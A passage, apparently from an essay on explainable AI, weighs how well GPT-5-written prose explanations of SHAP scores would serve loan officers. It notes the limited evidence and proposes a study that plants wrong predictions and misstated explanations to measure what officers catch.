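A loan officer would have a harder task, because the grinding software explains its own choice of settings, while a loan model estimates something uncertain about a person. The evidence for the text is also limited. Darm and colleagues show that their fast SHAP scores correlate almost perfectly with slower ones, but this tests the scores rather than GPT-5's sentences, and a formal user study is still planned. Hiding the raw scores suited these readers, but it also makes sentences that contradict the scores harder to catch.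 The software could keep the scores available through a link.

Prose explanations may not improve decisions. In the 2026 experiment, fewer people outperformed the AI after reading persuasive explanations. Researchers could adapt Kaur and colleagues' method to test loan officers, planting some wrong predictions and, separately, some sentences that misstate the scores. They would then count how many of each the officers catch and how many correct predictions the officers reject.
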